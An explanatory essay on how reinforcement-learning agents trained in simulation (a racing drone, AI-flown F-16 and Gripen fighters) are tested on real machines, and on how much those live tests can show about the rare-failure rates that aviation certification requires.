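# What Real-World Tests of Simulation-Trained Agents Prove for Safety Certification

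## How agents are trained in simulation and what certification asks of them

A simulation-trained agent is a control program that learned its behaviour mainly in a simulator and that its developers then froze for use on a real machine. Such agents have raced drones, walked legged robots over rough ground and flown a modified F-16 fighter in trials over California. Where a failure could kill people, a regulator normally has to certify the machine before it enters service, which means formally finding that it meets the safety requirements for its use. Developers can usually present a live test, which is a trial on the real machine in its real surroundings. How much this test helps the regulator depends on how the agent learned its behaviour and what the regulator has to establish.

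### Learning by trial and error

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for good outcomes. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, and a learning algorithm keeps adjusting it so that it collects more. The product is a policy, the rule that turns what the agent observes into what it does. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, define it as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

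J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula has no term for safety, so training accounts for it only if engineers write it into the reward or add a separate constraint. Imrie and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does not account for the risk in intermediate decisions.

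The racing drone Swift is a good example because *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes nearly every part of its training. Swift's policy takes in 31 numbers: the drone's position, velocity and attitude, the corners of the next gate, and the policy's previous action. It outputs four numbers: the total thrust and three rotation rates. The reward adds up progress towards the next gate, a bonus for keeping that gate in the camera's view, and a term that favours smooth commands. Hitting a gate or leaving the permitted space subtracts 5 points and ends the run. A hundred simulated drones practised in parallel for 100 million interactions, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. During training, a second network, the critic, estimated how well the policy was doing, using exact positions that a real drone never has.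 Only the policy network went onto the drone. It has two layers of 128 units and no readable instructions for when to turn, so an inspector cannot check it against a written requirement as one would check ordinary code.

Agents are trained in simulation partly because practice on the real machine would take far too long. The robot-control model RT-1 needed about 130,000 demonstrations, which took 13 robots 17 months to gather, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works. In simulation, thousands of copies of a four-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the learned behavior then worked on the physical robot. Real practice would also be dangerous because agents learn by making mistakes, and a crash that takes 5 points off a simulated drone's score would kill the crew of a real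 fighter.

### The sim-to-real gap

A simulator only approximates reality, and training fits the policy to the simulator, including its errors. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy can even score well by exploiting those errors. The sim-to-real gap is the resulting difference between how an agent or machine behaves in simulation and how it behaves in reality. They trace the gap to many causes, most of which fall under physics, sensors, timing and other actors.

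Every simulator simplifies contact, friction and airflow, and most leave out batteries, so they miss how a motor weakens as its battery drains. Many simulators also represent sensor error as random noise of a fixed size, whereas real errors drift and depend on the surroundings. A phone's location on a map, for example, can jump across the street between tall buildings. Latency, the delay between an event and the agent's action taking effect, is another difference, and a controller that acts on old information can overcorrect. Other actors may be the hardest to model. Simulated people tend to follow preset patterns, whereas real people react to each other unpredictably, as when two strangers meet in a corridor and both step to the same side.

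Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between one policy's results in the two, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. Nobody can remove the reality gap, because friction, noise and delay are too complex to copy exactly. The performance gap can still be small if the policy tolerates the differences.

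### Domain randomization

Domain randomization aims to produce that tolerance. Before each practice run, the simulator draws new values for properties such as mass, friction, sensor noise and delay from ranges the engineers chose. The policy isn't given these values, so it must either behave in a way that works across all of them or infer the current ones from recent observations. Training maximises the average of J over the draws. If reality lies inside the ranges, the real machine should be like one more variation of the simulator. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the F-16 trials, told *Aerospace America* that the hope was for real dynamics to be "some intersection of all the domain randomizations you've done in training".

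Randomizing the simulator has a fair record of producing systems that work in the real world. According to He and Xu, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector in 2017 purely on synthetic images with random textures and lighting, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later, Peng and colleagues randomized mass, friction, damping and latency in simulation, and their robot arm pushed real objects without further training. But randomization alone was not enough for the four-legged robot that Tan and colleagues trained, also in 2018. They first had to build a better model of the motors and then randomize what remained uncertain.

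Engineers still set the randomization ranges largely by experience. If the ranges are too narrow, real conditions may fall outside them; if they are too wide, the policy becomes cautious and performs worse than it could. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with a policy trained under domain randomization, in a simulator with realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensor errors, and the randomized policy could not finish a single lap. This was only one comparison, run by the team that developed Swift, and other ranges might have done better. Still, it shows that one can conclude little from the fact that a policy was trained with randomization without knowing what was varied and by how much.

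Training for average performance can also leave an agent unsafe in rare combinations of bad conditions, such as a heavy load with a slow actuator and a gust. These barely change an average over millions of runs, so training does little to improve how the agent handles them. Some methods optimise the worst few per cent of cases instead, which He and Xu consider worthwhile when failure would be serious but wasteful otherwise. Neither approach covers effects that nobody thought to include in the simulator.

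### The ladder of tests

Between training and service, developers usually take an agent through a sequence of tests, each closer to real use:

1. **Simulation of rising fidelity.** Developers screen many candidate agents in fast, crude simulators and promote the best to slower, more detailed ones.
2. **Hardware-in-the-loop test.** On a bench, the real computer, sometimes with real sensors and actuators, runs against a simulated world in real time, so that genuine delays and noise enter the loop.
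3. **Live test under supervision.** The agent controls the real machine while a human, or a safety monitor (a separate, simpler system that steps in when a limit is near), stands ready to take over.
4. **Operation.** The machine does its job without a test crew, inside its operational domain, the declared conditions in which it is meant to work.

In its guidebook on the developmental testing of autonomous systems, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) recommends a similar mix of extensive simulation, live trials with virtual elements, and protection at run time.

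The number of trials falls sharply as testing becomes more realistic. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions for the agents in the F-16 trials, but only a little over 100 test points in the air. A test point is one planned manoeuvre or condition within a flight.

### What certification requires

Civil aviation has the most explicit numbers. A new aircraft type needs a type certificate, and *Aircraft certification*, a guide from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes four steps to getting one. First, the manufacturer presents the design, which will be judged against the safety requirements in force on the date of application. Second, the manufacturer and the agency agree how to demonstrate compliance with each requirement. Third, the manufacturer carries out the demonstration. Fourth, the agency issues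 the certificate if the evidence satisfies it. For a large aircraft, the whole project has a five-year limit, which the agency can extend. Compliance can be demonstrated through flight tests, ground tests, analysis and simulation. No single flight test determines whether the aircraft is certified, but a successful one counts as evidence for particular requirements.

How strict a requirement is depends on what happens if the function fails. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies each failure condition on large transport aeroplanes by its worst effects and limits its average probability per flight hour accordingly.

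| Class of failure | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

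The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, by the FAA's account, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse, which left one per ten million hours for all system faults together. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, and the regulators thought this impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

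10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The later European guidance, *AMJ25.1309*, says the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". The one-in-a-billion limit is therefore a convention, and it applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed to it have proved acceptably safe in service, but warns against relying on the number alone. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

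A learned policy fits this scheme awkwardly because the ceilings suit parts that break at random, such as pumps and circuit boards. When a policy turns the wrong way in an unusual crosswind, it is doing what its training produced, so the fault is closer to a design error. For complex functions, where nobody can test every state, the FAA accepts disciplined control of the development process as the way to limit design errors. This guidance does not cover fighter jets or warehouse robots, but scaling the required proof to the severity of a failure is still useful for them. An agent that can only choose a slower route needs much less proof than one that can fly into the ground.

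### Three claims a live test might support

The most modest claim is that the agent can do the task, and a few successful runs are enough to establish it. Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions, which shows beyond reasonable doubt that a simulation-trained agent can race a drone at their level.

A separate claim is that the agent behaves as it did in simulation. Supporting it requires a comparison with the simulation, not success at the task. One way is to feed the commands recorded on a real run into the simulator and measure how far the simulated path departs from the real one, which Aljalbout and colleagues call offline replay error. The comparison and the task outcome can disagree. *Aerospace America* reports that some of the simulated missiles in the F-16 trials were impossible to evade. An agent that lost to one of them exactly as the simulator had predicted would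 have failed the task but still supported the claim. An agent can also succeed when the simulator was badly wrong, if the task leaves enough room for error.

Certification depends mostly on a third claim, that the agent fails rarely enough for the harm its failures could do. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute eight of Swift's ten losses to a collision with a gate or with the opponent, so roughly one in three of its 25 races ended that way. A racer has reason to take such risks, but that collision rate would defeat any argument for Swift's safety, even though the same races prove its skill. When a failure could be catastrophic, test flights alone cannot supply the evidence. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. They calculated that ten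 copies, tested side by side, would run for an expected 114,155 years before the first failure.

Published research on robots gives better evidence of skill than of reliability. He and Xu graded one claim of successful transfer from each of 185 papers. In 145 papers, the experiment isolated what had supposedly transferred, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication. They chose the papers by hand, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

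Agreement between flight tests and simulation matters because it could connect a short flight programme to a claim about rare failures. Billions of simulated runs might stand in for flight hours that no one will ever fly, but the simulator would have to match reality throughout the operational domain, not only at the hundred or so points where someone checked. Otherwise, the runs show only how the agent behaves in the simulator.

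## The case that live flights show skills carry over from simulation

An agent may win millions of simulated dogfights because it flies well or because it has learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator. More dogfights in the same simulator cannot show which, but a flight in a real aircraft can. An official on one of the first programmes to put such agents in a fighter told AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, that flying them was critical to "validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". Developers and test pilots on later programmes have made good arguments for the same view.

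### What a flight can reveal

A live test can refute the claim that a skill carries over, provided that an agent without the skill would probably fail the test. In terms of odds, the weight of a result is:

odds of transfer after the flight = odds before × P(result | skill transfers) ÷ P(result | skill does not transfer)

Suppose that an agent whose skill transfers would behave as predicted on nine flights out of ten, while an agent that had learned the simulator's errors would do so on only one in ten. A single flight that matches the prediction then multiplies the odds that the skill transfers by nine. If the manoeuvre is so gentle that either agent would probably manage it, a successful flight barely changes the odds. Test pilots therefore have a reason to test agents near the aircraft's limits and against opponents who move unpredictably, and a few demanding flights can provide more evidence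 than many easy ones.

Flights also expose faults that nobody put into the simulator. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an aircraft that learned in simulation to chase down a target. The policy had trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second, but in early flight tests the telemetry arrived only 10 to 20 times a second. Training runs had also ended as soon as the interceptor reached its target, so the policy never learned what to do next. In three of six engagements, the aircraft flew straight through the target's position and then manoeuvred aggressively to bring it back into view.

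Those six engagements used a virtual target, a position that software fed to the controller. The researchers had started with harder tests, which went badly, and they could not tell whether the controller or the perception system was at fault. With the virtual target, the aircraft flew much as it had in simulation. This is a good reason to mix simulated elements into live tests, because engineers can then check one part of the system at a time. But using a virtual target also narrows the conclusion, and the researchers call the transfer successful only "controller-wise".

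Finally, a live flight that matches a prediction made in simulation is evidence for both the agent and the simulator, because the prediction depends on both. If the simulator was accurate in the conditions flown, it is more likely to be accurate in similar conditions that no one has flown in.

Most of the evidence from fighters comes from two aircraft. The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to mimic other aircraft and test experimental controls. The Gripen E is a fighter made by the Swedish company Saab, which has flown its own agents and Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing.

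| Flights | Target or threat | How the agent knew about it | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Combat Evolution, December 2022 | Computer-generated opponents | Software | No major issues, some unspecified differences from simulation |
| Air Combat Evolution, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Data sent by the F-16 | No takeover by the safety pilot in the dogfights, wins and losses withheld |
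| Have Remy, 2025 | Simulated missile | Software | Over 100 test points, participants satisfied with transfer |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Crewed T-38 trainer | Infrared sensor on the X-62A | 27 intercepts, number of attempts not given |
| Centaur on Gripen E, 2025 | Crewed Gripen D on the third flight | Sensors on the Gripen E | "50/50" |
| Saab's agents on Gripen E, announced November 2026 | Not given | Not given | "Validated under real flight conditions" |

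### Air Combat Evolution

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began Air Combat Evolution in 2019 and chose dogfighting as its test problem. In August 2020 an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme then skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft and flew agents from four organisations on the X-62A in December 2022. Crews varied the starting conditions, the simulated opponents and the simulated weapons. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected. The announcement does not describe them. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights that month, shared with an Air Force programme whose agents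 fought a simulated opponent from beyond visual range.

Air Combat Evolution had made 21 flights over three test periods by September 2023, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. In the last period, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the crews began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, the jets drew 176 feet closer every tenth of a second. An agent that had learned the wrong timing in simulation would have had little margin for error, so this was a demanding test by the standard of the odds above.

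The safety pilots on board never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. This is some evidence that its skills carried over from simulation, but it covers only the dogfights, and the X-62A also has automatic safety trips that disengage an experimental controller near a limit. The school's chief test pilot told The Air Current that these trips had made every flight "low risk", even with "completely unproven robots" in control.

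Officials cited national security in declining to disclose how often the agents won, Breaking Defense reported in *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron added that asking who won does not capture the nuance of the testing. He is right about safety, since an agent can lose a dogfight without endangering anyone. But a co-founder of Shield AI, one of the four organisations, told TWZ that its fighter agent wins 99.9 per cent of engagements. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level* (2024). Neither said how many of the wins came in live flights.

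Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* is more useful because it gives the standard an agent was expected to meet in simulation before it flew: a kill rate above 90 per cent in matches it fought on the offensive and a death rate below 10 per cent in those it fought on the defensive. The developers also scored smoothness of control, efficient use of g-forces and accuracy with the gun. Without the same figures from the flights, readers cannot compare the agent's performance in the air with the simulator benchmark.

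Shield AI does report one specific problem. In early flights, pilots found that the agent closed too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to the distance to the target, and engineers built it into training. The company says that precision and safety improved immediately. It presents the episode as an example of simulation and flight not matching "one-to-one", but the fault may have been in the reward. The agent may have closed just as fast in the simulator. If so, the behaviour carried over perfectly, but the agent had been trained to do the wrong thing. In either case, the problem came to light only when pilots flew with the agent.

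The people who ran the programme did not say that it had made the agents certifiable. James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, said in DARPA's video that no civil or military pathway existed to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems. He had moved to DARPA by July 2026, when agents began flying standard F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit, and he was still cautious. In DARPA (2026), he says that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform, and how far anyone could trust it, in the confusion of modern warfare.

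### Have Remy

The Have Remy project aimed to test whether skills learned in simulation carry over to flight. Throughout 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, on agents that could dodge missiles. According to *Aerospace America*, which gives the fullest account, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents, ran them through simplified, randomized scenarios, and moved the best to more realistic simulators. In the last stage, the students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in flight.

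At least five agents then flew over California that autumn, in about half a dozen flights in total. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed a button to hand over control. The agent flew until it had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Then the crew took over and either landed or set up the next run. Lockheed Martin counts over 100 test points, an average of roughly 20 per agent if five flew and fewer if more did.

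The aircraft, the air and the g-forces were real, but the missile and the warning of it existed only in software. Some coverage blurs this distinction. The opening sentence of MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* contradicts the headline by mentioning a simulated warning. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* makes clear that the missile was simulated but also says that the onboard AI "detected" it, although there was no missile for a sensor to detect. The Aviationist (2026) points out that real evasion also involves chaff, flares and jamming, but the published accounts of these flights describe only manoeuvring.

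None of this undermines the project on its own terms. As with the interceptor's virtual target, a simulated missile lets engineers test how an agent handles a real aircraft without also testing how it finds a threat. Because some of the missiles were impossible to evade, the participants judged the project by whether agents trained by its method could go from simulation to flight, not by how many missiles the agents dodged. The three participants whom *Aerospace America* interviewed, two Air Force officers and a Lockheed Martin manager, all said the agents could. They know the tests well, but they were judging their own project.

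The agents usually did what the crew expected, such as weaving or rolling upside down and pulling. On one run, however, an agent turned left by banking right and pushing, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled back on the stick. A pilot's turn would have pressed the crew into their seats, but this one put the canopy on the outside of the turn and left the crew floating out of their seats. The aircraft then dived. James Wang, the flight test engineer in the front seat, called the flight "extremely nauseating".

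An unexpected negative-g turn is not enough to show that transfer failed. A human pilot would avoid the turn because it is unpleasant, but that gives an agent no reason to avoid it unless engineers penalise it in the reward. If the agent made the same turn in the simulator from the same starting point, its behaviour carried over to the aircraft, even though that behaviour was odd. If it made an ordinary turn in the simulator, something about the real aircraft had changed its behaviour, which would be a more serious finding. *Aerospace America* reports only that the turn was unexpected.

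### HAVE HEAT and the missing sensors

In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Air Force test pilot Search (2025) questioned how much the X-62A could show, writing that it lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, non-cooperative adversaries and any mission beyond air-to-air combat. The lack of sensors matters most for transfer. In Air Combat Evolution, the opponent's aircraft supplied all the data the agent needed, so the agent did not have to find its opponent. Search estimates that this data came to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could produce megabits every second, much of it ambiguous. An agent that has received only clean coordinates has not been tested on sensor errors. For example, a radar can misjudge range and speed, a warning receiver can report threats that are not there, and an infrared camera can lose a target against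 a sky with too little contrast.

HAVE HEAT, flown in April 2026, gave a partial answer. The X-62A carried an infrared search-and-track pod, which finds aircraft by their heat and emits no signal. The pod tracked a T-38, a real, crewed jet trainer, and passed its data to an agent that steered the X-62A into position for an intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts over eight flights. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, a spokesman for the test wing said that humans had locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfights, but this time the AI did so itself.

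This is stronger evidence than the earlier flights gave, because the agent had to cope with whatever noise and gaps the real sensor produced. It answers the first of Search's objections for one type of sensor, but the others largely remain. The mission was still air-to-air, and neither Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* nor Lockheed Martin describes the T-38 as jamming, hiding or fighting back. The figure of 27 is also hard to interpret, since the company does not say how many intercepts the agent attempted, how close it had to get, or whether the pod ever lost the target.

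The Air Force expected to finish fitting a radar to the X-62A by the end of 2026 and to resume more elaborate tests early in 2027. The crews could then see how an agent behaves when two real sensors disagree, which they can't learn by feeding it perfect coordinates.

### The Gripen E flights

The Swedish flights used real sensors a year earlier. Saab (2025) announced that Centaur had flown three times on a Gripen E, starting on 28 May 2025. The agent flew the aircraft through manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, on 3 June, it faced a real Gripen D, which it tracked with sensor data. The testers varied the starting distances and speeds, and also switched off the data from the command system to test the agent's robustness, according to Saab's Swedish text. Removing an input is a good test of transfer, because an agent that depends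 on it will probably do badly without it.

Saab has also come closer than the Americans to giving a score. Peter Nilsson, its head of advanced programmes, showed slides in October 2025 that answered "Who won?" with "50/50…in May". *AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025) gives no number of engagements, so this could mean one win out of two or ten out of twenty. According to the slides, the project started on 1 January and flew before the end of May, with a new version of the agent every week, each trained on about 30 years of virtual experience.

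They also call Centaur the first AI in "a fully certified series aircraft". The certificate covers the aircraft and does not mean that a regulator has found the agent's decisions safe. Their claim is that Saab could add an agent without building a special test jet, partly because the Gripen E keeps mission software separate from the functions that keep it flying.

Saab announced flights of its own agents on 3 November 2026. In a statement reproduced in Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, Saab says that the agents gathered millions of simulated flight hours, that one of them flew the Gripen E in combat scenarios beyond visual range, and that this skill has now been "validated under real flight conditions". The statement does not include the number of flights or engagements, the opponent, or any measure of how well the agent did.

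Nilsson made a stronger claim at a press briefing a few days earlier, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). He told reporters that Saab had been flying its own agents on the Gripen E for about two years, and that they were ready for operational deployment as soon as the Swedish air force could absorb them. That would put the first flights well before Centaur's supposed world first in May 2025. Both claims can be true if the earlier flights used a development aircraft, and AIN's photograph does show an early development Gripen E. Two years of flying could have produced a good deal of evidence, but the public has seen only one sentence of conclusions.

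### How closely did the flights match the simulator?

Lockheed Martin says that the Have Remy students gave feedback on new "monitoring algorithms", which assess how well an agent reproduces its simulated performance in the real world. It also says that its engineers could recreate an agent's flight behaviour in the simulator. If these tools work, they are more useful to a certification case than any number of successful missile evasions, because they directly compare flight with simulation. The company has not explained how the algorithms work, but there are two obvious ways to make the comparison.

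One way to check a simulator against a live flight is to start a simulated aircraft at the same point, let the same agent fly it, and measure how far the two paths separate. This tests the aircraft model, the sensors, the timing and the agent's reactions together. It can also make the simulator look better than it is, because a good agent will steer back towards a similar path even when the simulated aircraft responds wrongly to the controls. The other way is to replay the recorded commands in the simulator without the agent. Errors then build up uncorrected and are easier to see.

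Drone researchers have published comparisons of the first kind. For *Crazyflow* (2026), which presents a new drone simulator, they flew the same drone five times along each of four paths. For every flight they ran each simulator from the same starting state with the same controller, and calculated the typical distance between the simulated and real positions:

r = √(average of |x_sim − x_real|² over the flight)

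They then compared Crazyflow with three other simulators, flight by flight, and counted it as closer to reality only if it was closer on every path. Crazyflow met this standard against all three, with a level of agreement that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand. However, one of the other simulators kept crashing on the fastest path, so the comparison with it covers only three paths. The result ranks the simulators, but someone must also decide how large r may be before calling one close enough for a particular use.

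A real vehicle can complete the same manoeuvre as a simulated one even when the simulator gets the physics wrong. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares real and simulated runs of a J-turn, in which a car swings round to face the other way. Both cars performed the same rotation, so a pass/fail test based on rotation would have shown perfect agreement. But the simulated car's peak rate of turn was 208 degrees per second, and the real car's was 40. The simulated runs also reached more than ten times the limit of friction, which is impossible for a tyre on asphalt, while the real runs used about half the limit. An engineer could have spotted the impossible friction from the simulation alone, but the measurements on the real car also showed which of the simulator's other figures were wrong, and by how much.

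The announcements of the fighter flights don't include measurements like these. Lockheed Martin claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" and gives the number of test points, but not the distance between flown and simulated paths, the tolerance the engineers allowed, or how many points fell outside it. Saab gives less detail to support its word "validated". Secrecy is a fair explanation for some of these omissions, and a military authority deciding whether to field an agent could presumably ask for the data. The flights do establish that simulation-trained agents can control real fighters through demanding manoeuvres, but anyone without that data has to take the testers' word for how closely the manoeuvres matched the simulator.

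## The case that a few successes say little about rare failures

A few demanding flights can show that a skill carried over from simulation, but they are much weaker evidence that failures are rare. An agent that fails once in every 50 attempts is far too unreliable to carry people, yet it would get through 100 test points without a failure about 13 per cent of the time.

### The bound from a clean record

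Suppose that an agent has the same probability p of failing each trial, and that the outcome of one trial has no effect on the others. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

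| Trials, all successful | Failure probability may still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The rows for 27 and 100 trials match the number of HAVE HEAT intercepts and, roughly, the number of Have Remy test points. They are only illustrations, because neither campaign reported a run of failure-free trials by one agent. A single failure in 27 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 10.5 to about 16 per cent.

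The 95 per cent describes the method, which would pass an agent worse than the bound at most one time in 20. The probability that this particular agent is better than the bound also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95 per cent.

For a system that runs continuously, evidence is measured in hours instead of trials. At a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the chance of running T hours without failure is e^(−λT), and the 95 per cent upper bound on λ after such a run is about 3/T. Showing that an agent meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would therefore take about 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand. The limit is not unreasonably strict, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it exactly would still have about a 10 per cent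 chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*), and an aircraft has many systems that could fail.

Robot laboratories run even fewer trials than the fighter programmes. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), researchers in robot manipulation, where machines grasp and move objects, often have to make do with 10 to 60 trials on real hardware, and often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. The paper proposes a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough and gives partial credit, so a robot that completes 90 per cent of a task scores better than one that never moves. On existing data, the test needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than standard methods. But it only compares two policies, and one that is clearly better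 can still fail far too often.

### What the bound assumes

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are independent, the agent stays the same throughout, and each condition occurs as often in testing as it will in service. Real test programmes tend to violate all three assumptions, usually in ways that make the true upper bound on the failure rate higher than 3/n.

Test points in one flight share the same aircraft, weather, sensor calibration and crew. If 100 clean test points came from six flights, and everything that could make the agent fail stayed fixed throughout each flight, the later points in each flight would add no information. The record would count as only six trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 39 per cent instead of 3. The correct bound is probably somewhere between the two. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (m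 − 1)ρ, where m is the number of points per flight and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same flight. With 17 points per flight and a modest ρ of 0.2, the 100 points count as about 24 independent ones, and the bound is about 12 per cent. The published accounts of the fighter flights are not detailed enough to estimate ρ.

Splitting a total number of tests between agents has a similar effect. If five agents fly 20 clean test points each, the 3 per cent bound applies to their average failure probability. Any one agent has only 20 successes and could fail 14 per cent of the time. The 14 per cent figure is the relevant one for a regulator, who has to approve a particular agent.

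Developers also keep changing the agent, often because a test has exposed a fault. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) calls it conservative to treat a fixed program as new and count only the failure-free operation since the fix. A fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and the earlier record would not reveal it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise accepts test results as evidence of reliability only for the version tested. Retraining a policy can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault that prompted it, so the rule seems at least as reasonable for learned agents. It would have reset the count for Helsing's Centaur every week while the Gripen project was producing weekly versions.

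The assumption that test conditions match real operation is the hardest to meet. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) states that testing measures a failure rate only if each case occurs with exactly the probability it has in real operation. Test pilots sensibly concentrate on demanding manoeuvres, so their flights are not a representative sample of normal service.

An agent that survives hard tests may still fail in easy conditions. Engineers can expect a bridge designed for heavy loads to carry normal traffic, but Littlewood and Strigini reject the analogy for software, because software failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events and not from too much of some identifiable stress. A policy network may behave somewhat better than ordinary code, since small changes in its input usually produce small changes in its output. Even so, the learned interceptor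 aircraft completed the hard part of its task and went wrong just after reaching its virtual target.

### Where measurement stops

Rushby estimates that statistically valid testing can feasibly measure software failure rates down to about one in 10,000. Nuclear engineers have worked at this limit. A reactor protection system has to act only when something else has gone wrong, so testers can simulate repeated demands and check each response. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, so by Littlewood's figures it takes about 4,600 failure-free demands to support a claim of one failure in 1,000, and about 46,000 to support one in 10,000.

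Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the protection software at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, but only after licensing. Before then, experts judged the software using an analysis of the code, evidence about how it was written, and extensive tests that did not statistically represent real demands. They agreed that this evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, not the one in 10,000 originally required. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that the weaker claim was enough.

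Flight control is much further from what testing can measure. Butler and Finelli start from the single input. A flight controller typically reads its sensors ten or more times a second, and if each reading has a probability p of producing a failure, the chance of at least one in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

where K is the number of readings per hour. At ten readings a second, a ten-hour flight contains 360,000 of them. To keep the risk for the flight at one in a billion, p must be no higher than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Testing many copies at once does not make this practical. Even with 10,000 copies, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

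One way engineers have tried to get around the problem is to keep testing and fixing a program, then extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program from an earlier experiment. It failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08 per cent after they had removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-control target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. No one could check the assumption that the trend would hold so far beyond the data.

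The improvement slows because common faults show up first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults each caused trouble only once in 5,000 years of running. Retraining an agent on the failures its testers find should have the same problem, since testers will tend to find the frequent failures first.

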